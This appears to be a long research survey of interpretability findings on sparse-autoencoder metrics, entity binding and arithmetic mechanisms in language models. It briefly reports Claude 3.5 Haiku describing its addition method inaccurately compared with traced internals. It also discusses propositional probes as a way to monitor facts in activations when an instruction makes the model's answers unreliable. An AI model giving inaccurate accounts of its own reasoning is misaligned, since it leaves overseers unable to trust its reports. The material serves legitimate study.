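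Massive activations also inflate the share of the loss that a dictionary recovers. This measure is already generous because its baseline is a model with zeroed activations. Zeroing just four coordinates severely degrades LLaMA2-7B, so a dictionary that restored only those four would probably undo much of the damage. Some of the high figures for recovered loss may therefore reflect restored attention sinks.

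For these reasons, people who train SAEs often leave the first token out of the training data and the metrics. This works for models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, where only the first token has massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B it would miss the first period or newline, and in Mixtral-8x7B it would miss several kinds of token. Excluding every token whose vector is unusually long is safer. With either method, the dictionary may reconstruct the excluded tokens badly because it was not trained on them. Anyone who runs the model on reconstructions should therefore keep the original activations for those tokens. Otherwise the test will measure the effect of losing the attention sinks.

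Besides distorting metrics, keeping the tokens in makes a TopK SAE use its full quota of latents even on a token that a single latent could describe. This probably contributes to the instability that Delisle and Tan found.

### Is a large constant hard to explain?

A single latent can represent a massive activation if the activation has the same direction on every text. In a context of 1,024 tokens, that latent needs to fire on only about 0.1% of tokens, so it would be among the sparsest latents in the dictionary as well as the strongest. The first-token latent that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small comes close to this, though it is also weakly active on other tokens.

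The spike's variation is small relative to the spike itself but not relative to ordinary tokens. Across 100 texts, the two values in LLaMA2-7B had standard deviations of 141 and 83. Reproducing this variation would reduce the squared error by as much as reconstructing about 17 ordinary tokens from the example above. Yet the model performs equally well when the variation is removed. If the two values rise and fall together, normalisation removes the change before it reaches any sublayer. Some of a dictionary's reconstruction error on these tokens is therefore variance that the model never uses.

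Reconstructing the spike doesn't explain what it does. Labelling a latent "first token" doesn't show that the token switches heads off. That effect passes through the keys into the attention weights, which circuit graphs like those of Ameisen and colleagues hold fixed. The information that changes from token to token is how much attention each head moves away from the sink. Sinks could make a model easier to decompose, because if most heads in a large model leave most of their attention on a sink, relatively few may be doing anything worth explaining on a given token.

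Residual sinks are a harder case because they are large on most tokens. Qiu, Huang and colleagues report that they don't depend on particular inputs, so an SAE's bias can absorb the constant part, but capturing any variation between tokens would require dense latents. Those latents would reconstruct the coordinate accurately, but they would act by rescaling every other feature at once through the normalization divisor. A sum of directions can't represent one feature multiplying all the others, so it would be hard to tell what the latents do from their directions.

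## How do models keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity?

To answer "Where does Bob live?" after reading "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome.", a language model has to represent which city goes with which name. Representing the names and cities alone isn't enough, because "Alice lives in Rome. Bob lives in Paris." contains the same ones. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this the binding problem. The pairing is new in each text, so the model can't have stored it in its weights and must represent it in its activations.

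One old solution gives every combination its own unit. *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (2020), a study of artificial neural codes, credits this idea to Paul Smolensky's tensor products of 1990. Binding 1,000 names to 1,000 cities this way would take a million units for that one relation. Later schemes combine two vectors into one of the same length, but most of them produce a dense result even when both inputs are sparse. If language models used one of these dense schemes to bind names to cities, a sparse dictionary would have trouble reading the result, but they seem to use a simpler method.

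### Labels that the model adds to names and cities

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract label, which they call a binding ID, and adds a vector for this label to the activations of both members. In their notation, the activations for an entity $e$ and an attribute $a$ in pair number $k$ are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

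where the $f$ vectors represent the content and the $b$ vectors represent the label. "Alice" and "Paris" carry label 0, and "Bob" and "Rome" carry label 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the attribute whose label matches Bob's. The vectors $b_E(1)$ and $b_A(1)$ can differ, as long as the model treats them as a match.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA 30B. Their prompts gave each person's country and asked for the capital, but the logic is the same if the text names the city directly.

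If the account is right, each token's activations should hold all the information the model needs about that member of the pair. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. To test it, they ran the model on a second text, such as one in which Carol lives in Oslo, and copied the activations for "Oslo" over those for "Paris" at every layer. They kept the activations of the other names and cities fixed to stop the change from spreading through them. The model then placed Alice in Oslo and still placed Bob in Rome. When they also replaced the activations for "Alice" with those for "Carol", the model placed Carol in Oslo, and it gave roughly equal probabilities to all the answers when asked about Alice.

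This result would also fit a model that finds the city nearest to the name. Feng and Steinhardt therefore tested whether binding is independent of position. The models they studied encode position inside the attention calculation, so an activation's position can be changed without changing its content. They shifted the positions of the two names' activations step by step until the names had swapped places. If the model relied on position, its answers should have switched, but they hardly changed. Moving the cities had a small effect, because the model gave a city a higher probability when it came later, whichever person it belonged to.

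The most direct test swaps the labels. Only the difference between label vectors, $\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$, can be measured, because adding a constant to every $b$ and subtracting it from every $f$ would leave all the activations the same. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference by averaging over 500 texts, so that the names and countries cancelled out. Adding $\Delta_A(1)$ to the activations for "Paris" and subtracting it from those for "Rome" should make the model answer that Bob lives in Paris. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that matched the original text. Only the two attributes in the text counted as possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

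| Labels swapped on | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| Attributes only | 0% | 3% |
| Entities only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Both, with random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

A score near zero means that the model reliably gave the other person's attribute. If the intervention had only damaged the activations, the scores would have moved towards 50%, and applying it to both members of each pair would not have restored the right answers. The random vectors left the answers intact when Feng and Steinhardt applied them to the attributes or entities alone, so the effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

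The labels occupy a continuous subspace rather than forming a fixed set of tags, and the model distinguishes them by their distance from each other. In LLaMA 13B, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with combinations of the measured difference vectors, including some with negative coefficients. The model answered well when the two new labels were far enough apart, but its accuracy fell to about 50% when they were close together.

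Labels also carry over from one kind of text to another. In a test on text about three people, where guessing would score 33%, difference vectors from the same task gave 88% accuracy. Vectors from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and vectors from short biographies gave 47%. Swapping labels worked better in larger models of both the LLaMA and Pythia families. On one question-answering task, the model binds attributes to entities in a different way, so binding IDs are common but not universal.

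### From labels to readable facts

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui later studied what the label subspace represents in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024). They found a low-rank subspace that mainly encodes the order in which pairs appear, and showed that changing it changes the binding. This is compatible with position independence because the model appears to assign the label by order when it first reads the pair, and can then use the label without checking where the tokens are. They only studied questions that ask for an entity's attribute, and did not identify the parts of the model that write or read the subspace.

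Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used a binding subspace to read whole statements out of Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 with 5,120 dimensions. They found the subspace with a Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, which here captures how changes to a name and changes to an attribute act together. Swapping only the top 50 dimensions between two people was enough to swap their attributes. This worked even in texts with three people, although the researchers had computed the matrix from texts with two. Random subspaces of any size failed to swap the attributes without also swapping the content.

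They then defined the binding similarity of two tokens $s$ and $t$ as

$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^\top\, U S^2 U^\top Z_t,$$

where $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ are the tokens' activations at layer 15, the columns of $U$ span the subspace, and $S$ weights its directions. "Rome" should have a higher similarity to "Bob" than to "Alice". A propositional probe first uses simple linear classifiers to find the names, countries, occupations and foods in a text. It then attaches each attribute to the name with the highest binding similarity and returns statements such as "Bob lives in Italy".

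Feng and colleagues trained the probes on texts built from fixed sentence templates, each giving three facts about each of two people. They tested the probes on new template texts, on short stories written from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. One measure was the Jaccard index, which is the number of statements that the probe's list and the correct list share, divided by the number that appear in either. The probes scored 0.99, 0.90 and 0.78 respectively, compared with 1.00, 0.98 and 0.78 for asking the model about each fact. The probes got every fact in a story right 55% of the time, compared with 93% for asking the model.

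The binding subspace accounts for much of the probes' success. When Feng and colleagues replaced it with a random subspace, the score on template texts fell from 0.99 to 0.33, close to the roughly 0.36 expected from a probe that finds every word but pairs the words at random. In a text with three people, however, the similarity measure based on the subspace did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

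The probes could be useful when a model's answers are unreliable. When Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" in front of the template texts, the model gave a completely correct list only 7% of the time when asked, but the probes still produced one 98% of the time. This shows that the facts remain readable in the activations. It is weaker evidence that the model has a correct view that it does not report, because the instruction leaves the sentences about the two people unchanged, and a probe that reads the pairing from those sentences should keep working.

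### Pointers and addresses

Binding IDs describe how the model stores a pairing but not how it finds the right attribute when asked a question. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this retrieval step in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The prompts are short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one of them believes a container holds.

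Researchers found a recurring pattern that they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a label. One copy, the address, stays at an earlier token alongside information that might be needed later, the payload. The model moves the other copy, the pointer, to the token where it computes the answer. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key, and when the two match, it brings the payload forward. The question comes after the text, so it makes sense for the model to store information under labels and retrieve it when needed.

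In the running example, one lookback uses the label for Bob to retrieve the label of his city ("the second one"), and another uses that label to retrieve the word "Rome". Prakash and colleagues tested for this intermediate step by patching, or copying the last token's activations from one run of the model into another. In one example, the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer is coffee. The other story swaps the order of the characters and changes the drinks, so the correct answer is tea, which is mentioned first. If the last token held the answer itself, copying its activations into the original story would produce "tea". If it held a pointer to the first drink, the model would follow that pointer in the original story and answer "beer", which is correct in neither story.

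Patching anywhere from layer 34 to layer 52 consistently produced "beer", while patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test cases. The model therefore seems to work with a reference to the answer for about 18 layers before it looks up the word. Similar experiments found the labels on the character and object tokens in layers 20 to 34 and on the drink tokens in layers 33 to 38.

Some stories also stated that one character could see what the other did. The model seems to give this sentence its own label, which later tokens use to look up what the observed character did. Patching the sentence changed the answer at layers up to 23, and patching the question changed it after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when both were patched. A lookback would produce this pattern, because changing only the pointer or only the address leaves the two mismatched.

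Prakash and colleagues ran the main experiments only on stories that the model answered correctly, and no story had more than two characters. They also report results from Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

### Three ways to find the same answer

Retrieval by order is unreliable in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied lists of up to 20 groups in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and distinguished three mechanisms. A positional mechanism retrieves the attribute of the group at a given position, such as the second. A lexical mechanism retrieves the attribute of the group that contains a given word, such as "Bob". A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer token.

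The reflexive mechanism is needed for questions like "Who lives in Rome?" Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the token "Bob" can't contain anything about Rome, which comes after it. The model therefore can't find "Bob" by searching for a token marked with Rome, and must instead obtain a pointer to "Bob" and follow it.

All three mechanisms give the same answer on an ordinary text, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts to distinguish them. Adapted to the running example, the original text pairs Alice with Paris, Bob with Rome, Carol with Oslo and Dan with Lima, and the question is about Dan. The second text pairs Bob with Paris, Alice with Oslo, Carol with Rome and Dan with Lima, and the question is about Alice. The researchers copied the last token's activations from the second run into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The positional mechanism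 would then produce Rome, the city of the second group in the original text. The lexical mechanism would produce Paris, because the original text places Alice there. The reflexive mechanism would produce Oslo, the answer to the second question.

In the smallest Gemma model, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last of 20 groups. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from groups near the right one. The lexical and reflexive signals, which are sharper, had more influence there. Which of the two mattered more depended on whether the answer came late or early in its group. A single mechanism was enough to explain the results of earlier studies because their lists had only two groups, and so no middle.

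Another possible explanation for the reflexive result is that the patched activations already contained the word "Oslo" rather than a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the test with an answer that did not appear in the original text. The model did not produce this answer when they patched the same layer as before, but it did when they patched the next layer. The activations at the earlier layer therefore held a pointer, which failed because the word it pointed to was not in the original text.

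They combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score $Y_i$ of the candidate answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve that is widest for groups in the middle, and the other two terms each raise the score of a single group. For 20 groups, the formula has 44 fitted numbers. The formula scored 0.95 on average against the smallest Gemma model's predictions, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical probabilities. A purely positional rule that always picks group $i_P$ scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability.

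The comparison is somewhat unfair to the positional rule, because a rule that puts all its weight on one group scores badly whenever the model spreads its predictions across groups. A version that gave the positional term a single sharp peak but kept the other two terms scored 0.85. The high score also describes how the model behaves on inputs that the researchers designed to make the three signals conflict.

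Longer texts weaken the mechanisms unevenly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted neutral filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total. The lexical mechanism lost influence, and the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long text.

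### Changing facts and several people at once

Real texts give several facts about each person and change them as they go along. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a grid in activation space in which each cell stands for an entity and a relation, such as Bob and where he lives. The model uses the cell to find the matching attribute. A single label for Bob could not separate his home from his birthplace if both were cities. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a small group of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models that passes on an updated binding when an entity's state changes. In Gemma, the binding signal appears in both the queries and the keys of these heads, while in Llama it is mostly in the keys, so the same behaviour can have different internal signatures in different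 model families.

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether one token can carry bindings for two people at once. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters, with four sentences implying one of 15 traits for each character. They trained four linear classifiers to predict the traits from the activations at the end of each sentence, and a router that learned which classifier to use for each character at each point in the text.

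One classifier came to specialise in the character the text was currently describing, and another in the previous character. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity and prior-entity slots. The two classifiers' weights were almost uncorrelated (0.11), so the direction for "this person is patient" is quite different from the direction for "the previous person was patient".

The model uses the two slots differently. The prior-entity slot helps with questions about the order of characters and with detecting that neighbours have opposite traits. For direct questions, such as the name of the tall person, the model relies only on the current-entity slot, even though a linear classifier can also read the answer from the prior-entity slot. As with the long patch vectors in vision models, the model may not use information that a classifier can read, and the same caution applies to propositional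 probes.

Some sentences force a reader to bind two people at the same word. In "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", both verbs need "food" as their object. Bogdan and Lindsey tested models on pairs of such sentences. For example, they followed this one with a sentence that reverses the roles and replaces food with drinks, then asked what Bob prepares. Large models including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o struggled, but the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest newer models may have developed better ways of binding. The evidence is only behavioural, and the sentences are grammatically unusual, so the weaker models may have failed to parse them rather than been unable to make two bindings at once.

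### Why binding strains a fixed dictionary

Like the additive formula, an SAE represents an activation as a sum. The activation for "Rome" is $f_A(\text{Rome}) + b_A(1)$, so one latent could represent the city and another the label. The label latent would fire on Rome in this text, on a blue circle in another, and on somebody's occupation in a third. Its best name might be "belongs to the second pair", which is accurate but doesn't tell an interpreter what the second pair is, since that depends on the rest of the text. The labels also form a continuous space and work by their distance from each other, so an SAE may divide that space in ways that don't match even the order of the pairs.

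Training may favour an SAE that does not separate the two parts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that an SAE can reduce the number of active latents by learning a single latent for a combination such as "red triangle" instead of separate latents for the colour and the shape. With 1,000 cities and 20 positions in a list, combining each city with each label would take 20,000 latents and save one active latent per city token. Combining each of 1,000 names with each city would take a million latents, and most of those pairs would be too rare for the SAE to learn.

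Alternatively, the SAE may leave the label out, because the label's vector could be too short relative to the content it accompanies to be worth an active latent. The usual error measure, FVU, would not reveal the loss, because errors of the same length contribute equally to it even if their effects on the model's answers differ. In Feng and Steinhardt's control, moving the activations by the label difference reversed nearly all of the answers, while moving them by a random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

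Even if an SAE reconstructed every label perfectly, it would have no latent for the fact that Bob lives in Rome, because that fact is a match between labels on two tokens and an SAE processes one token at a time. An attention head makes this match by comparing a query with a key, so circuit graphs that hold attention patterns fixed also leave it out. Propositional probes avoid this problem because they compare pairs of tokens.

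Some context-dependent signals are easier to name than others. "The previous person was patient" refers to the surrounding text, but it means the same thing in every text, so a latent for it could have a stable description. The dense pairs in Gemma 2 2B that seem to follow a document's topics may be harder to name. Sun and colleagues suggest that such directions challenge the assumption that a direction has one meaning everywhere.

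The model retrieves a person's city in a few steps. It labels each name in order, copies the label to the token for that person's city, finds the label for the name in the question, and attends to the city with the same label. In longer lists, it also uses the name itself and a direct pointer. A person can understand each step and test it by swapping labels, without naming any particular label vector.

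## Is arithmetic in language models one algorithm or many small heuristics?

The evidence favours the view that language models add by combining many partial rules that each narrow down the answer, although many of these rules seem to use one simple geometric representation of numbers. Addition could have been as compact as binding names to cities, which a model does in a few steps that a person can state and test. The school method, for example, needs only a table of one-digit sums and a rule for carrying, and it works on numbers of any length. A model could also have memorised many sums from its training text.

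### Finding the neurons that add

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. All four models turn small whole numbers into single tokens, so "226-68=" has four tokens and the model gives its answer at the last one. The researchers ran a model on one problem with answer $r$, then replaced the output of a single attention head or MLP with its output on another problem with answer $r'$. They scored the effect as

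$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1,$$

where $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the replacement. The score is high if the replacement makes the second answer more likely or the first answer less likely.

In Llama3-8B, only a few attention heads mattered for arithmetic. Each copies information from one number or the operator to the last token, where the MLPs in the second half of the model compute the answer. To test this circuit, Nikankin and colleagues fixed everything outside it at its average activation and measured the correct answer's score relative to the highest score of any token. They scaled the result, called faithfulness, so that 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 means it does no better than a model with every component fixed. Six heads plus the MLPs reached 0.97 for addition, while multiplication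 needed 20 heads and reached 0.90. A circuit can have high faithfulness and still answer wrongly, since the ratio is 0.96 when the right answer scores 24 and a wrong one scores 25.

In the MLPs of layers 16 to 31, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness, or about 3,200 neurons for each operator. Roughly 45% of the neurons that matter for one operator are unique to it, so each of the four operators needs its own list of neurons.

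### What each neuron responds to

The researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and found that many neurons follow a recognisable rule. One neuron in layer 24 fires when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range, so it helps with 226 − 68 = 158 and many other problems. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and pass that information to later layers.

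They then defined families of rules and tested every neuron against them. For a rule that applies to $k$ problems, they took the $k$ problems to which the neuron contributes most, and labeled the neuron with the rule if at least 60% of those problems fit it. One neuron can have several labels. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator follow at least one rule.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied the same test to Llama-3-8B. The table shows how many of the addition neurons they studied fall into each family when the problem is written in symbols. The examples are illustrative.

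| Family | Example of a rule | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Digit pattern in the answer | The tens digit is 6 | 808 |
| Remainder of the answer | The answer is even | 596 |
| Range of the answer | The answer is between 240 and 270 | 387 |
| Digit pattern in one number | The last digit is 8 | 222 |
| Range of one number | The first number is below 50 | 167 |
| Range of both numbers | Both are below 100 | 63 |
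| Other | The answer is exactly 64 | 61 |

About four-fifths of these labels refer to the answer, so most of the neurons seem to act on partial information about the sum rather than on the two numbers separately.

The 91% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a neuron can fail to match the rule on four problems in ten and still earn the label, and a large menu of rules gives each neuron many chances to match one. Removing neurons gives stronger evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons of one rule to zero, average accuracy on the problems that fit the rule fell by 29 points from 95%, more than it fell on other problems. They attribute the modest drop to some neurons missing problems that their rule covers, and to each problem fitting several rules, so that the others still support the right answer. Removing neurons that matched several of a problem's rules lowered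 accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

### Do the rules replace an earlier method?

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Pythia-6.9B switches from one arithmetic method to another during training, as some small networks do. They examined published snapshots from step 23,000, the first with reasonable arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000. The final set of rule-following neurons built up gradually. At each earlier snapshot, neurons that kept the same role until the end accounted for an average of 79% of the total contribution from rule-following neurons. Removing 25 of the neurons relevant to a problem in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so there was no sign of a second method working alongside these neurons.

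Pythia-6.9B is poor at arithmetic. On numbers up to 300, it gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama3-8B. So its training history can't show whether a model that becomes much more accurate also comes to rely on a more general method.

### Numbers as waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on addition until it got 99.74% of new sums right, then read off its best guess after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30 the guess was rarely exact but often within 10 of the answer, so the model was refining an estimate rather than recalling a stored sum.

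The scores that individual layers add to the candidate answers form waves when laid out in numerical order. When the answer was 108, one MLP raised the scores of all the even numbers, and another raised the scores of numbers ending in 8. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different lengths, showed strong components with periods close to 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, plus some very long ones. The long waves raise the scores of numbers of about the right size, and the short waves separate neighbouring numbers. For example, a wave with period 520 that peaks at 108 is only about 0.007% lower at 107, but a wave with period 2 that peaks at 108 is at its lowest point at 107.

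In this model, the MLPs mostly handled approximate size and the attention layers mostly handled remainders. Removing the long waves from the attention outputs, or the short waves from the MLP outputs, did not hurt accuracy. Without pre-training, the same network trained on sums did not develop the short waves and was less accurate, but it reached perfect test accuracy when Zhou and colleagues gave it number embeddings from a pre-trained model.

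Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without fine-tuning. They model the residual stream at a number $a$ as

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top},$$

where the periods $T_i$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100 and the matrix $C$ turns these nine values into a full activation vector. A number then has a position on a line and on four circles. One circle records whether it is even, another its last digit, and the largest its last two digits.

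To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a problem with the wrong first number and then patched in the helix for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by an average of 7.21 at the best layer, about 86% of the 8.34 gained by patching in the full original activation. Patching in only the nine directions in which the activations vary most, a generic summary the same size as the helix, raised it by 6.13. The helix does worse than the nine directions for integer division, for multiplying by 1.5 and for solving $x - a = 0$, so numbers probably have further structure that these tasks use.

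### Working through 36 + 59

In the helix account, the model adds by rotating. On the circle for last digits, each unit is a turn of 36°. To add 36 and 59, the model adds their angles on this circle, 216° and 324°. The total is 540°, the same position as 180°, which represents 5. On the largest circle, each unit is 3.6°, so the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°. They add to 342°, the position for 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small networks. In GPT-J, a few attention heads bring the helices for both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the answer.

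Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used the latents of a cross-layer transcoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and found two parallel paths. On the rough-size path, a latent that responds when a number near 36 is added to a number near 60 activates another for totals near 92. On the last-digit path, a latent that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9 activates another for totals ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Because numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, the rough estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the answer to pick out the right one.

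When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again and found the same paths as before, which differ from the method the model described. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text and separately learned to add.

Interventions support the separation of the two paths, though their effects don't always match what the latents' labels imply. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the latents for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the latents for the 9 in 59, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

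In the heuristics account, many rules contribute to the answer. As a simplified example, suppose only four neurons are active for 36 + 59, and each adds one point to every number that fits its rule. The rules are that the answer lies between 90 and 120, has 9 as its tens digit, ends in 5, and is odd. The table compares each number's total with the sum of four waves of equal height, one for each period of the helix, that all peak at 95.

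| Candidate answer | Points from the four rules | Sum of the four waves |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 94 | 2 | 1.12 |
| 97 | 3 | 1.49 |
| 105 | 3 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 3 | 4.00 |

Both methods favour 95, but they can fail in different ways. The rules are partly redundant, so 95 still wins by 3 points to 2 without the rule for odd numbers, but it ties with 195 without the range rule. The waves clearly separate 95 from its neighbours but barely separate it from 105, so a noisy version of this method would often be wrong by exactly 10. They can't separate 95 from 195, because the two numbers have the same position on every circle. The model would need the linear part of the helix to tell them apart.

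### Are these rival accounts?

The helix account mostly describes the vectors that a neuron reads, while the heuristics account describes when the neuron fires. A simple nonlinearity can turn a helical input into a heuristic. Suppose a neuron receives the input $\cos(2\pi(a-2)/5) - 0.5$ and fires when this is positive. The cosine is 1 for 2, 7, 12 and so on, and at most 0.31 for every other whole number, so the neuron fires only for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Nikankin and colleagues labelled a neuron in layer 17 of Llama3-8B with this pattern.

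Some of their digit patterns also look like waves. They describe one neuron in the last layer of Llama3-8B as detecting answers whose tens digit is 6. The ten numbers it promotes most, which include 63, 163, 364 and 963, all end in 63 or 64. A wave of period 100 with its peak between 63 and 64 would produce this pattern. Another neuron in the same layer most strongly promotes the numbers from 250 to 259. A wave of period 100 would favour 150 to 159 just as much, so the circles alone don't explain this neuron. Anthropic's researchers also found latents for answers that begin with particular digits, which the Fourier description doesn't capture.

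Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models use one method, the Clock algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues argue that the waves are only part of a larger collection of rules. Results from GPT-J are consistent with both views. The most important 1% of neurons (4,587) are enough to solve 80% of the problems when the researchers fix the rest at their averages. Replacing the top neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserves about 75% of that performance. The lost performance could come from rules that don't involve waves or from imprecise fits.

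The Clock account also lacks its central step. Rotating one angle by another requires multiplication, as in

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y,$$

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the models compute these products. GPT-J's neurons add up their inputs and apply a nonlinearity, so they would have to approximate the products. Llama3.1-8B has MLPs that multiply two projections of their input, which should make rotation easier, yet the helix for the sum explains less of its behaviour than it does for the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that these gated MLPs are the reason and accept that the Clock may be one of several methods that a model uses together.

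Attention and MLPs also have different roles in the 2024 and 2025 wave studies. In GPT-2-XL, attention computes remainders, while in GPT-J the MLPs do most of the computation and only 5 of the 20 most important heads write the sum directly to the output. GPT-2-XL is older and smaller, and Zhou and colleagues trained it further on addition, so how it divides the computation is a less reliable guide to other models.

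### What the 2026 studies add

Naganna and colleagues asked whether Llama 3 models use the same neurons when an arithmetic problem appears as symbols, as Python code or as a word problem. This matters because accuracy varies with the format, with Llama-3-8B solving 97% of a set of multiplications in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. They ranked the neurons separately for each format. The three lists overlapped most at around 50 to 100 neurons per layer, which suggests a shared core. Fixing the shared neurons at their average activations damaged performance in every format, while fixing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

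Naganna and colleagues also took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction and 80–85% for multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each format.

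The copying experiment is weaker evidence than the overlap. A linear classifier can already read the answer from the activations at layer 19, and the copied neurons come from layers 16 and above. Many of them therefore already carry the right answer, so the model would probably produce it even if the failed run had reached its own answer by a different method. The neurons' roles also vary across formats. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats, and the average across the four operators was 31%.

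Some attention heads are also part of the circuits for more than one task. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses a circuit for sums of three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Two of the circuit's heads that carry the numbers to the last token are the ones Nikankin and colleagues found for problems with two numbers.

These results describe small models from 2024, and the evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku is nearly as old. The models behind the heuristic and helix accounts encode a whole number as one token. Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into digits, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) excludes Qwen2.5-7B from its arithmetic tests because that model uses more than one token for most two- and three-digit numbers. Such models must first assemble a number from its digits unless they work digit by digit,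 which would be closer to the school method. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified account of arithmetic an open problem.

### A list without a summary

Part of the reason for the long list is mathematical. A transcoder latent, like a neuron in GPT-J, adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. If the inputs from the two numbers are $p(a)$ and $q(b)$, then

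$$[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)].$$

If a latent fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs on those two problems have a positive total. Its inputs on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so it must also fire on at least one of them. No latent can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step. Intermediate latents must first recognise particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9 for a sum ending in 5. There are 55 pairs of last digits if order doesn't matter, and five of them have a sum ending in 5. Llama's gated MLPs don't have this constraint, but a transcoder trained on them does, so some entries in its dictionary may come from the form of the dictionary rather than from the model.

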